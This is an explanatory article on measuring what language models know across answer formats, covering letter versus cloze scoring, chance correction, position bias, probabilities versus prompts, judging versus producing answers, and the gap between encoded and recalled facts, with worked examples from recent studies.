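# Can testing one kind of output show what a language model knows?

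## What is an output channel, and what can go wrong when knowledge is read from one?

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. The large language models behind today's chat assistants are neural networks, which are webs of small computing units. Developers train a network by having it guess the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusting the units' settings to improve its guesses. In the process, the model learns a good deal of grammar, arithmetic and information about the world. Testers usually measure how much it has learned by asking it questions and counting the right answers.

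An output channel is one way of getting an answer out of a model and scoring it. For example, a tester can have the model pick a lettered option, complete a sentence, judge a claim, write an answer, define a concept or apply it to a case. Channels often give different results for the same model and subject, so a score means little unless one knows which channel produced it. Expressed knowledge is what a model's outputs show under a stated test. Latent knowledge is knowledge that someone attributes to the model although a given test of its outputs does not show it.

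### From a prompt to a text

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the lists using the earlier tokens. The lists inside the stack are the model's hidden states. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

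Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in *Speech and Language Processing* with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax converts to probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. Adding ten to all four logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. So for a test with two possible answers, such as YES and NO, the informative quantity is the logit margin, the difference between the two answers' logits.

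The model then chooses a token, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would produce "the" about a third of the time. A setting called temperature divides the logits before softmax. Raising it evens out the probabilities, and lowering it concentrates them on the most probable tokens. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to .59, and at 0.1 it rises to .95. The model then appends the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the computation. For example, a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* produces "Charles" first and "Darwin" on the next round.

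The decoding method alone can change a test result. If "all" were the correct answer to a one-word question, the model above would be right every time under greedy decoding but wrong more than half the time under sampling at the ordinary temperature of 1.

Testers can take a reading at any of these stages if they have access. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish open-weight models, whose makers release the network's internal settings for anyone to run, from closed models, which outsiders can use only through a website or a programming interface. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of mathematics questions with three options each, scores open-weight models by the probability they give to each option. It scores closed models by the text they write, because testers cannot see their probabilities. A difference between an open model's score and a closed model's score on this benchmark may therefore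 come partly from the difference in channel.

### One question in six channels

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two of the channels with a question about which of coal, oil, solar and natural gas best describes a renewable energy source. The same question works for the other channels with a little rewording.

| Channel | What the model receives | What the tester scores |
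|---|---|---|
| Letter choice | The question, with the four options listed as A to D | Whether C, the letter for solar, gets the highest probability of the four |
| Cloze scoring | The question alone | Whether "Solar" gets a higher score as a continuation than the other three answer texts |
| Yes/no verdict | "Is solar power a renewable energy source?" | Whether the model favours Yes over No |
| Free text | "Name a renewable energy source." | Whether the written answer is correct |
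| Definition | "What makes an energy source renewable?" | Whether the explanation is correct |
| Application | "An island gets its electricity from the tides. Is its supply renewable?" | Whether the verdict on the new case is correct |

*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, treats letter choice and cloze scoring as two formulations of one task, but only letter choice requires the model to compare the options and match its pick to a label. Cloze scoring leaves the options out of the prompt. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) adds a hybrid that lists the options without letters and scores the full text of each, so the model still compares them but doesn't have to match its pick to a label.

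Cloze scoring also forces a decision about length. The score of an answer is its log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the question and the tokens before it:

$$\ell(a) = \sum_j \log P(a_j \mid \text{question}, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

Every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities, so short answers have an advantage. Suppose a model gives "Solar" a probability of 0.20, "Natural" 0.30, and "Gas" after "Natural" 0.60. "Natural Gas" then has a probability of 0.18 and a log-likelihood of −1.71, slightly below the −1.61 for "Solar". Lee and colleagues divide the sum by the number of tokens to remove this length bias. That raises "Natural Gas" to −0.86 and leaves "Solar" at −1.61, so the model now picks "Natural Gas" and gets the question wrong. Neither rule is a mistake, and Qian and colleagues test another that subtracts the log-probability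 the answer would have without any question, so that a phrase gains nothing from being common everywhere.

The choice of metric also affects what a test shows. Accuracy scores each question as 1 or 0. Qian and colleagues point out that a model's probability for the right answer can rise steadily during training while its score stays at 0, until that answer becomes more probable than the alternatives. Recording the probability itself shows the gradual increase.

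### Correcting for chance

Channels differ in how often a blind guess succeeds: half the time with yes/no questions, a quarter of the time with four options, almost never in free text. The usual correction subtracts the chance score and rescales what is left, so that guessing comes out at 0 and perfection at 1:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Suppose a model gets 55% in two channels, yes/no questions and four-option questions. Corrected for chance, its score is (0.55 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.10 on the yes/no questions and (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40 on the four-option questions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar correction to tests with chance rates from one half to one fifth, on the grounds that raw scores reflect the test's format as well as the model's behaviour.

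Scoring methods differ in how they treat results below chance. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on the understanding of audiovisual art, allows negative scores. A right answer to a four-option question earns 1 and a wrong one −1/3, so guessing averages 0. Qian and colleagues' version sets anything below chance to 0. A model that gets 10% on a long four-option test is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so something is steering it away from the right answers, and a floor at 0 hides that.

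The correction also assumes that a model without knowledge guesses evenly, and many do not. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 yes/no prompts about words such as "probably" and "might". Most models leaned towards Yes or towards No whatever the logic required. If Yes is correct for 60 of every 100 questions, a model with no knowledge that always answers Yes gets 60%, or 0.20 after correction. Hasan and colleagues therefore compute accuracy separately for the questions where Yes is right and those where No is right, and report the lower of the two, which is 0 for the always-Yes model. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance.

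### Readings from inside the model

An internal readout estimates what a model represents from its hidden states rather than its output, so it requires access to those states. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from the hidden states, such as whether a claim is true. Another is the logit lens, which the post *interpreting GPT* introduced. It reads off a next-token guess at each layer. These guesses gradually approach the model's final one and often come close to it long before the last layer.

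The two kinds of reading can disagree. With the prompt "The capital of France is", a lens may rank Paris first several layers before the end, while the final output gives Paris less probability than that ranking suggests. Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a page on a personal website, uses this example to argue that "the model knows X" is shorthand, and that a claim about capability has to state which reading it is based on. That seems right for internal readouts too. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) caution in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model, and that a model may never use information that a probe can extract from it.

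### Facts and concepts

A model might know different kinds of things, including facts and concepts. Among the sentences Jurafsky and Martin use to show what word prediction can teach, one names Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own*. That is a fact, a single claim that is true or false. Another sentence lists roses, dahlias and peonies and ends in "flowers". It carries a little information about a category, which can be applied to new cases. People have long disputed what it takes to have a concept, but the practical difference for testing is fairly clear. A model could have memorised that solar power is renewable and still be unable to say anything sensible about tides or firewood. A tester can put one fact in many wordings, but a concept covers an open-ended range of cases, and any test samples only some of them.

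*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning. On a family of elementary ordering problems, even strong models did reasonably well up to some level of complexity but failed a condition that covers the whole family. A higher score can therefore mean that a model succeeds on a wider range of problems without having mastered the task. This standard is demanding, since people also lose track of long orderings and we don't conclude from this that they lack the idea of order.

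### Competence and performance

That disagreement rests on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between knowing a language and using it. Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is how well it shows in behaviour under particular conditions. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) restate the distinction without presupposing a human mind. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

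Millière and Rathkopf insist that performance can be better or worse than competence. A student may do well on a test by cheating, or do badly despite knowing the material because they panic. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who test language models almost always allow only for good performance without competence.

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of interference that could affect a model's performance as panic affects a person's. First, the test may demand an extra skill. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which of two sentences, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", was better English, and separately compared the probabilities the models gave to such sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, presumably because judging a sentence is a different skill from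 tracking its grammar. Second, a model may get too little computation. One experimental model, filling a gap in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks and jars, favoured the wrong word after a few internal steps and the right one after more. Third, mechanisms can conflict, as in small networks that have learned a general method for a kind of addition but whose memorised answers still interfere with it.

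It is not always clear what counts as extra. Models do well on letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so MNO becomes what?", but worse when the puzzle uses a scrambled alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took the drop as evidence that models lack a general competence in analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which models do badly without tools. More puzzles like these would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether counting is part of what the puzzle is meant to test.

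A determined defender of a model could use this reasoning to excuse any failure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests that we can still attribute a capacity to a model after it fails only if a plausible explanation accounts for the failure better than the absence of the capacity would. The defender has to name the obstacle, and ideally show that performance recovers when it is removed.

### Two wrong inferences

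Reading knowledge from a single channel can lead to two mistakes. One is to assume that a model that passes a test knows the answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports training a small model to pick the correct option from the options alone, without the question. It reached 83% on a version of TruthfulQA, a well-known benchmark, but it had not learned the answers to the questions because it never received them. Even when a model passes such a test without this kind of shortcut, the result shows only that it can separate a right answer from the wrong ones beside it, which is a weaker ability than producing the answer.

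Choosing the right option without seeing the question can still take real ability. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds that models which reason at length before answering sometimes infer the missing question from the options and then solve it. This defence is weaker for the trained classifier, because its training rewarded any regularity that separates right options from wrong ones.

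The other mistake is to conclude that a model lacks knowledge because it failed a test. Van Duijn and colleagues compare a model with a child who fails a test because she does not understand how the question is worded. A model that has learned only to predict text may be unable to reply in the required format yet still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. A model with a fixed bias towards No will fail every question whose answer is Yes, including any it could answer correctly through another channel. Developers may also have trained a model to withhold an answer it could otherwise give.

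## Does a model get the same result when the answer format changes?

A model often gets a different result when the answer format changes, even if the question stays the same. Part of the difference arises because a blind guess succeeds more often in some formats than in others. Another part comes from skills a format requires beyond the knowledge being tested. Only the difference that remains after accounting for both can be evidence about the knowledge itself.

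### What each format requires

To answer with a letter, a model must not only know the answer but also follow an instruction and match its choice to a label. A small model may give solar power a higher probability than coal and still fail to connect solar with the letter C. Cloze scoring avoids both demands but depends on the exact wording of the answer. If the listed answer is "photovoltaic generation", a model may give it a low probability only because people rarely write that phrase.

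In a true/false question, the model has to reject false claims as readily as it accepts true ones. Fill-in questions leave a gap in a sentence and open questions give no hint, so the model has to produce the answer itself. The tester then has to decide which wordings to accept. A program that looks for an exact match with "Charles Darwin" would reject "Darwin". Many testers therefore use other language models to grade written answers, and the graders' mistakes affect the score.

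### One set of questions in four formats

*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares formats directly, using 11,842 multiple-choice questions that still make sense without their options. Language models rewrote each one as a true/false claim, a fill-in question and an open question, with three wordings per format. A model solved a question in a format if it got at least two of the three wordings right. A program read the multiple-choice letters and true/false verdicts, and three language models graded the written answers by majority vote. The automatic grades matched human grades on 95% of a sample of 200 responses.

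GLM4-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, solved 77% of the questions in at least one format but only 12% in all four. Guessing could produce much of the 77%, so the gap may exaggerate the model's inconsistency. A model with no knowledge would solve half of the true/false questions by guessing. It would also solve between 16% and 25% of the four-option questions, depending on whether it guesses afresh for each wording or sticks to one answer. Across these two formats, it would solve about 60% of the questions in at least one.

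GLM4-9B's 12% success rate across all four formats is better than it looks. The model solved only 25% of the questions in fill-in form, so it could not have solved more than 25% in all four. If success in one format were unrelated to success in another, the rate would have been 2%.

The table gives the scores by format. The corrected column applies the usual correction for chance, assuming four options per question. Some source benchmarks have more options, and accounting for them would raise the corrected score for letter choice.

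| Format | GLM4-9B | Corrected for chance | After letter-only training | After mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter choice | 47.7% | 0.30 to 0.38 | 53.2% | 51.6% |
| True/false | 62.6% | 0.25 | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Fill-in | 24.8% | 0.25 | 22.6% | 28.0% |
| Open | 26.6% | 0.27 | 26.6% | 30.7% |

Before correction, true/false looks far easier than writing an answer. After correction that lead is gone, and only letter choice keeps an advantage.

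The last two columns show results after Liu and colleagues trained the model further on separate questions. They trained one version only on letter-choice questions and another on the same number of examples, but with 30% of the questions in all four formats. Letter-only training raised the letter score by more than five points but did not improve open answers, while mixed training raised the open-answer score by four points. Since neither version was trained on the test questions, the mixed training probably helped the model use what it already knew.

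Some of that gain may depend on the wording of the rewritten questions, especially in the true/false format, where false claims could have features that give them away. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks from another source, the same mixed training raised the open-answer score only from 23.4% to 23.5% and slightly lowered the true/false score.

Larger models are more consistent without such training. GLM4-32B solved 26% of the questions in all four formats, more than twice the share solved by the smaller model in its family.

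### Models that answer by position

Lettered tests can also mislead because some models favour an option for its place in the list. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) scored eight models with fewer than two billion parameters by both letters and cloze. One of the benchmarks they used, HaluEval, pairs a correct answer with a made-up one and always lists the correct answer first. The smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% when the researchers reversed it. Its average across the two orders was 49%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and its cloze score was 47.6%. TinyLlama-1.1B favoured the second option, scoring 18.8% in the original order and 80.2% in reverse. A tester who used only the original order would have concluded that SmolLM2-135M knew far more than TinyLlama-1.1B.

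On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, four of the eight models scored higher answering by letter than with cloze scoring, presumably because they could compare the options. Three of the other four fell to chance when answering by letter.

The choice of format can also change what a study concludes about an intervention. Abbas and colleagues were interested in quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision to save memory. They measured how 4-bit quantization changed the HaluEval accuracy of SmolLM2-1.7B:

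- Cloze scoring, averaged per token: up 9.8 points
- Cloze scoring, summed over tokens: up 0.8 points
- Letters, original order: down 13.6 points
- Letters, averaged over both orders: down 7.3 points

Across 64 such changes in different models and benchmarks, the cloze and letter results had a correlation of only 0.10. Noise would have kept the correlation below 1 even if both methods measured the same thing. To estimate this limit, the researchers randomly split each set of questions in half and checked how well the halves agreed. The reliability was 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for letters, so the highest expected correlation was about √(0.70 × 0.84) = 0.77. Rotating the options through every position raised the observed correlation only to 0.13, so position preference cannot fully explain the low correlation.

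A model's preference for one answer position can also hide what it knows. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 minimal pairs of Ukrainian sentences. The sentences in each pair differed in one element, which made one standard and the other not. The researchers asked each model which sentence was standard, A or B, and then asked again with the sentences swapped. Ten models chose the same letter both times on more than 95% of the pairs, and large models were among them. The models that could answer the question were all instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow requests. No base model, trained only to predict text, picked the same sentence in both orders more than 20% of the time.

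Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that the prompted score of such a model reflects its position preference and not its grammar. That is right about the letters the model picks, but seems too strong for the score they computed, which averages the margin between the two letters over both orders. Suppose a model's preference for A adds 3 units to the margin for A, and its preference for the standard sentence adds 0.5 to the margin for that sentence. When the standard sentence is A, the margin in its favour is 3.5. When it is B, the margin is −2.5. The model picks A both times, but the position preference cancels out in the average, leaving a margin of +0.5, which counts as correct.

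This would explain how the base version of Gemma 3 12B got an averaged score of 84.6% even though it chose the same sentence in both orders on only 19% of pairs. A position preference alone would have given a score near 50%. The model could not reliably answer the question, but its probabilities still depended on which answer was right.

### Changing how answers earn points

Most multiple-choice tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies six alternative scoring schemes from educational testing to 31 models. One of them, negative marking, deducts points for wrong answers and lets models abstain. Another, elimination scoring, has models name the options they think are wrong. A third, answer until correct, tells a model when it is wrong and lets it try again. With four options, a right answer earns 1 point on the first try, 2/3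 on the second, 1/3 on the third and 0 on the fourth.

Confidence-based marking can give very different scores to the same answers. The model states low, medium or high confidence with each answer. A right answer then adds 1, 2 or 3 points, and a wrong one subtracts 0, 2 or 6. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.6 points per question if it always states low confidence, but −0.6 if it always states high confidence. To score well, it has to state confidence that matches its chance of being right, and high confidence gives the highest expected score only when that chance is above 80%.

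Negative marking and confidence-based marking ranked the models much as ordinary accuracy did. The elimination and answer-until-correct formats changed the rankings more than rewording the ordinary prompt did. Some models also eliminated the option they had chosen when asked for the answer directly. Within a model family, this was less common in larger models and in those that reason at length before answering.

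Scores from the answer-until-correct format also agreed best with LLM Arena, a site where people vote for the replies they prefer. This is a good reason to use the format to predict which models people will like, but a weaker reason to think it measures knowledge better, because recovering after a correction is a separate skill. Models also differ in how willing they are to answer. *Check The Scoreboard* reports that Command-R+ often abstained while the GPT-5 models rarely did, and abstaining can reflect caution as easily as ignorance.

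### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

Researchers who study grammar in language models ran into the same problem earlier. To test whether a model has learned that a plural subject takes a plural verb, they can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Or they can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call the second method metalinguistic because the model has to answer a question about language, not just use it.

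One study compared measuring a model's word probabilities directly with using metalinguistic prompts, which ask the model about language. It tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judge single sentences, and pick the better of two sentences. Each task had three metalinguistic prompts. Direct measurement nearly always gave equal or better results, and the two methods agreed less as the prompts became less like plain word prediction. With prompts, models that performed above chance did better at comparing two sentences than at judging one alone.

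Hu and Levy concluded that failing a metalinguistic prompt does not show that a model lacks the grammatical rule. They suggested that if models have a competence distinct from their performance, it lies in the probabilities they assign to sentences. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected this distinction for language models. He argued that people can correct a slip if they have more time, but that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence and that more time would not help it. Hu and Levy replied that models do correct errors when they see worked examples or write out their reasoning first.

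Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked which models' results are most affected by extra task demands. They took the idea of task demands from research on children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with one to 70 billion parameters. They compared prompts with probabilities, as described earlier, and producing an answer with choosing one. In both comparisons, the gap between the more and the less demanding method tended to be smaller for larger models. It also shrank during the training of one model, OLMo 7B.

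The Pythia family was an exception, with a gap that stayed mostly flat across sizes. Size also had no significant effect for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as one in which a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one when given just those two, but the answers they wrote themselves were usually neither, so the preference is weak evidence that they solved the puzzle.

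### What later work has changed

Later studies confirm the pattern for small models but not for all large ones. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 instruction-tuned models on emphasis. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good reply and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. All the models gave the good reply a higher probability more often than chance, and for the smaller models, comparing probabilities was more accurate than prompting. For the larger Gemma 4 models, asking which of the two replies was better was much more accurate than comparing probabilities. A prompt of this kind also produced the study's best result, 95.3%.

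Pasternak suggests that models rarely write capitals or bold type for emphasis without a reason, which makes their probabilities for such sentences a noisy measure. When the model only has to compare two sentences in the prompt, how unlikely it is to write them doesn't matter. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols. Accuracy fell with both methods, but more with probabilities. Having the model choose between two sentences was significantly more accurate than using probabilities in 12 of 34 comparisons, up from five.

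Answer format also affects results on scalar inferences, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), measuring probabilities directly gave lower accuracy than prompting in all but a few small Flan-T5 models.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) raises a more basic objection to treating probability as competence. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, so a higher probability may show only that a sentence is common, not that the model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For example, standard Ukrainian uses a special form of a name when addressing someone, so that Oleh becomes "Olezhe", but many people use the ordinary form. In the Ukrainian study, the 19 models gave a higher probability to the standard form in only 15% of pairs, compared with 95% for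 subject–verb agreement.

An instruction-tuned version of Lapa, a model adapted to Ukrainian, got 58% of these 300 pairs about names right by probability. When it was asked directly, with its answers averaged over both orders, it made only about 20 errors in the whole set of 1,444 pairs, so it must have got at least 93% of the name pairs right. The model seems to have learned both the rule and the fact that people often break it, and a probability test of this kind mostly measures the second.

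Pasternak compares probabilities to how a person produces language and prompts to how they understand it, and argues that researchers need both. On this view, neither a failed prompt, as Hu and Levy warn, nor a low probability is conclusive evidence that a model lacks knowledge.

### Judging an answer and producing one

People usually understand language better than they produce it. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models in pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean and what they can appropriately say. They tested models as speakers, which had to produce a suitable response, and as listeners, which had to judge whether a given response was suitable. For example, a speaker asked for the age of the current king of France should point out that France has no king, while a listener only has to notice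 whether a reply does so. The study covered 14 models and three tasks, but only three of the models took the task on false assumptions.

Many models did better as listeners, but some of the differences are hard to interpret. On one set of questions with false assumptions, Mistral-7B responded correctly about 2% of the time and judged responses correctly a little over 30% of the time. But the listener chose from three labels, so random guessing would also have been right about a third of the time. A second task gives firmer evidence because both roles had two possible answers. Models either chose between words such as "the" and "a" to complete a German sentence or judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Qwen-3-14B was 56 points more accurate as a listener.

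GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern on the same task. As speakers, they completed every sentence correctly, but they were 14 and 18 points less accurate as listeners. This may be because a speaker only needs to pick the better of two words, while a listener has to decide how odd a sentence can be before it counts as inappropriate.

On this task, most models were also less likely to complete a sentence correctly if they had judged it correctly. GPT-4o, for example, correctly completed 64% of the sentences it had judged correctly and all of those it had misjudged. The comparison can rest on very few sentences if a model misjudges few, but these results provide no evidence that judging a sentence correctly helped a model complete it correctly.

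Formatting caused some of the most extreme results. On the third task, logical deduction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 5% as a listener, but Sieker and Zarrieß's program could read only 5% of its replies because the rest did not follow the required format. The score therefore shows almost nothing about whether the model could recognise a valid deduction.

### Why some gaps can go only one way

Some comparisons of producing and judging don't use prompts. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) uses token probabilities to measure the distinction, citing Hu and Levy's findings as a reason not to ask models for judgements. But if both scores come from the same probabilities, they may not be independent tests.

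Suppose a model continues "The capital of Australia is" with these probabilities, where each city is a single token:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Model 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Under greedy decoding, Model 1 writes "Canberra", so it must also rank Canberra above Sydney, Melbourne and every other token. Model 2 writes "Sydney", but it still ranks Canberra above Melbourne. A model can therefore rank the right answer above a rival without producing it, but it cannot produce the right answer without ranking it above every rival. In symbols, if the target *t* has the highest probability in the vocabulary *V*, it also has a higher probability than any single rival *r*, leaving ties aside:

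$$t = \arg\max_{w \in V} P(w) \;\Rightarrow\; P(t) > P(r)$$

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) looked for a parallel to pure alexia, a condition in which brain damage takes away a person's ability to read but not to write. The parallel in a model would be producing a word without being able to rank it above a competitor. No model could show this under these definitions, so failing to find a case is not evidence about how models work.

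The rule can fail when a model samples its tokens, because it may write "Canberra" even if it gives "Sydney" a higher probability. It can also fail when answers are longer. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Middlemarch* and gives "George" a probability of 0.40 and "Jane" 0.35. After "George", its top choice is "Eliot", with 0.50, and after "Jane" it is "Austen", with 0.90. Greedy decoding writes "George Eliot", the correct answer, even though the whole answer has a probability of only 0.20, compared with about 0.32 for "Jane Austen". Such cases are hard to test fairly because the two answers should have the same number of tokens. Of the 50 pairs Saldaña Ulloa built for this purpose, only one had answers that were equal in length and longer than one token for both kinds of model he used.

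The rule also applies only when both scores come from the same prompt. Sieker and Zarrieß gave speakers and listeners different prompts, so GPT-5 could do better at producing than at judging. Hu and Frank gave the model the same problem for both producing and choosing. The answers often had several tokens, so the rule does not hold strictly, but it still makes the model much more likely to score higher at choosing than at producing.

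Guessing may also help explain why that gap shrank in larger models. It raises scores when a model chooses an answer but hardly at all when it writes one, so the gap starts out large and has room to shrink. The grammar results avoid this problem because guessing gives 50% under both methods. The gap shrank there too, although the effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

Scoring answers on a finer scale than right or wrong does not solve the problem. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the log-probabilities of the target, a rival and the model's top choice. A natural score for ranking is *a* − *b*, and one for production is *a* − *c*. Both scores include *a*, so anything that lowers *a* lowers both. Saldaña Ulloa disabled parts of three models and found correlations between 0.22 and 0.48 in the damage to the two scores. With the shared term removed, the correlation fell to 0.13, barely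 distinguishable from chance, and he withdrew his claim that the two abilities were linked.

### Telling knowledge from scoring

A difference comes from scoring if it disappears when a tester recalculates the scores from the same outputs. For example, correcting for chance removes GLM4-9B's lead on true/false questions. The 9.8-point gain in the quantization result for SmolLM2-1.7B almost vanished when the researchers added up log-probabilities instead of averaging them. Checking SmolLM2-135M's near-perfect HaluEval score required a second run with the order reversed, but that score also doesn't show what the model knew.

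Other differences reflect how well a model can use a format, rather than what it knows about the subject. Instruction tuning can teach a model to answer with a letter such as A or B, and training on several formats can improve its written answers to questions it wasn't trained on. Someone choosing a model for a particular job may care about these skills as much as about knowledge.

Even after correction for chance, models score higher when they choose a letter than when they give an open answer, and this gap is the most likely to reflect a difference in knowledge. A model may know enough to rule out three wrong options but not enough to produce the right one, much as people recognise names they cannot recall. The Ukrainian names suggest another kind of difference, in which one format tests whether a model has learned the rule and the other tests whether it has learned what people usually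 write.

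## Does failing to answer a question show that a fact is missing?

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have learned the fact, or it may have stored the fact and failed to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate these two cases using only a model's outputs. They say a fact is "encoded" if the model has stored it, and "recalled" if the model produces it when asked. They conclude that the strongest models they tested had encoded nearly all the facts in their benchmark, so most of the errors were failures of recall. These models probably do encode more facts than they recall, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the two terms are defined.

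### Scoring facts instead of questions

Most tests score individual questions, but Calderon and colleagues score facts. Each fact links two things named in a source text. The first to appear is the subject and the other is the object. Their running example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A direct question asks for the object (the Boardwalk) and a reverse question asks for the subject (Oasis).

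Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each. For Oasis, the questions would look like this:

| Type | Number | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 1 | The article up to the point where it names the club |
| Question in context | 1 | The same text, ending in a question about where the gig took place |
| Direct | 2 | "Where did Oasis play their first show?" in two wordings, without the article |
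| Reverse | 2 | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" in two wordings |
| Multiple choice | 4 | The direct and reverse questions, each with four options |

Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, and another language model graded the answers. The grade *g*(*q*) of a question is the fraction of answers that were correct, leaving out replies too vague or off-topic to judge. A model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5, which takes at least five correct answers if all eight can be judged.

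The two definitions use these passes differently. If *E* is the set of two context tasks for a fact *f* and *Q* is the set of four direct and reverse questions, then:

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in E,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two context tasks, and knows it if it passes all four of the other questions. Multiple choice counts towards neither. Calderon and colleagues argue that reproducing a fact once is enough to show that the model has stored it, but that real knowledge shouldn't depend on the wording or direction of a question.

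Models can also write out intermediate text before answering, which is called thinking here. Calderon and colleagues don't allow thinking in the context tasks, because a model might then work out a fact it had not stored. They ask the other questions both with and without thinking. This gives five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each for four of the models. "Completes" means the model passes at least one context task.

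| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Completes it and passes all four questions without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Completes it but passes all four only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Completes it but misses at least one of the four even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
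| Inference without encoding | Can't complete it but passes all four with thinking, perhaps by reasoning from the band's Manchester origins | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | Can't complete it and misses at least one of the four even with thinking | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. The strongest encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they answered without thinking. Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly. In the Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the model with one billion parameters to 23% in the model with 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

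### The definitions create part of the gap

The test for knowing a fact is much stricter than the test for encoding it. A model that passed each question 90% of the time, with or without the article and independently of its other results, would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of them. About a third of the facts would look stored but inaccessible, even though the article didn't help the model at all. For comparison, GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and knew 62%.

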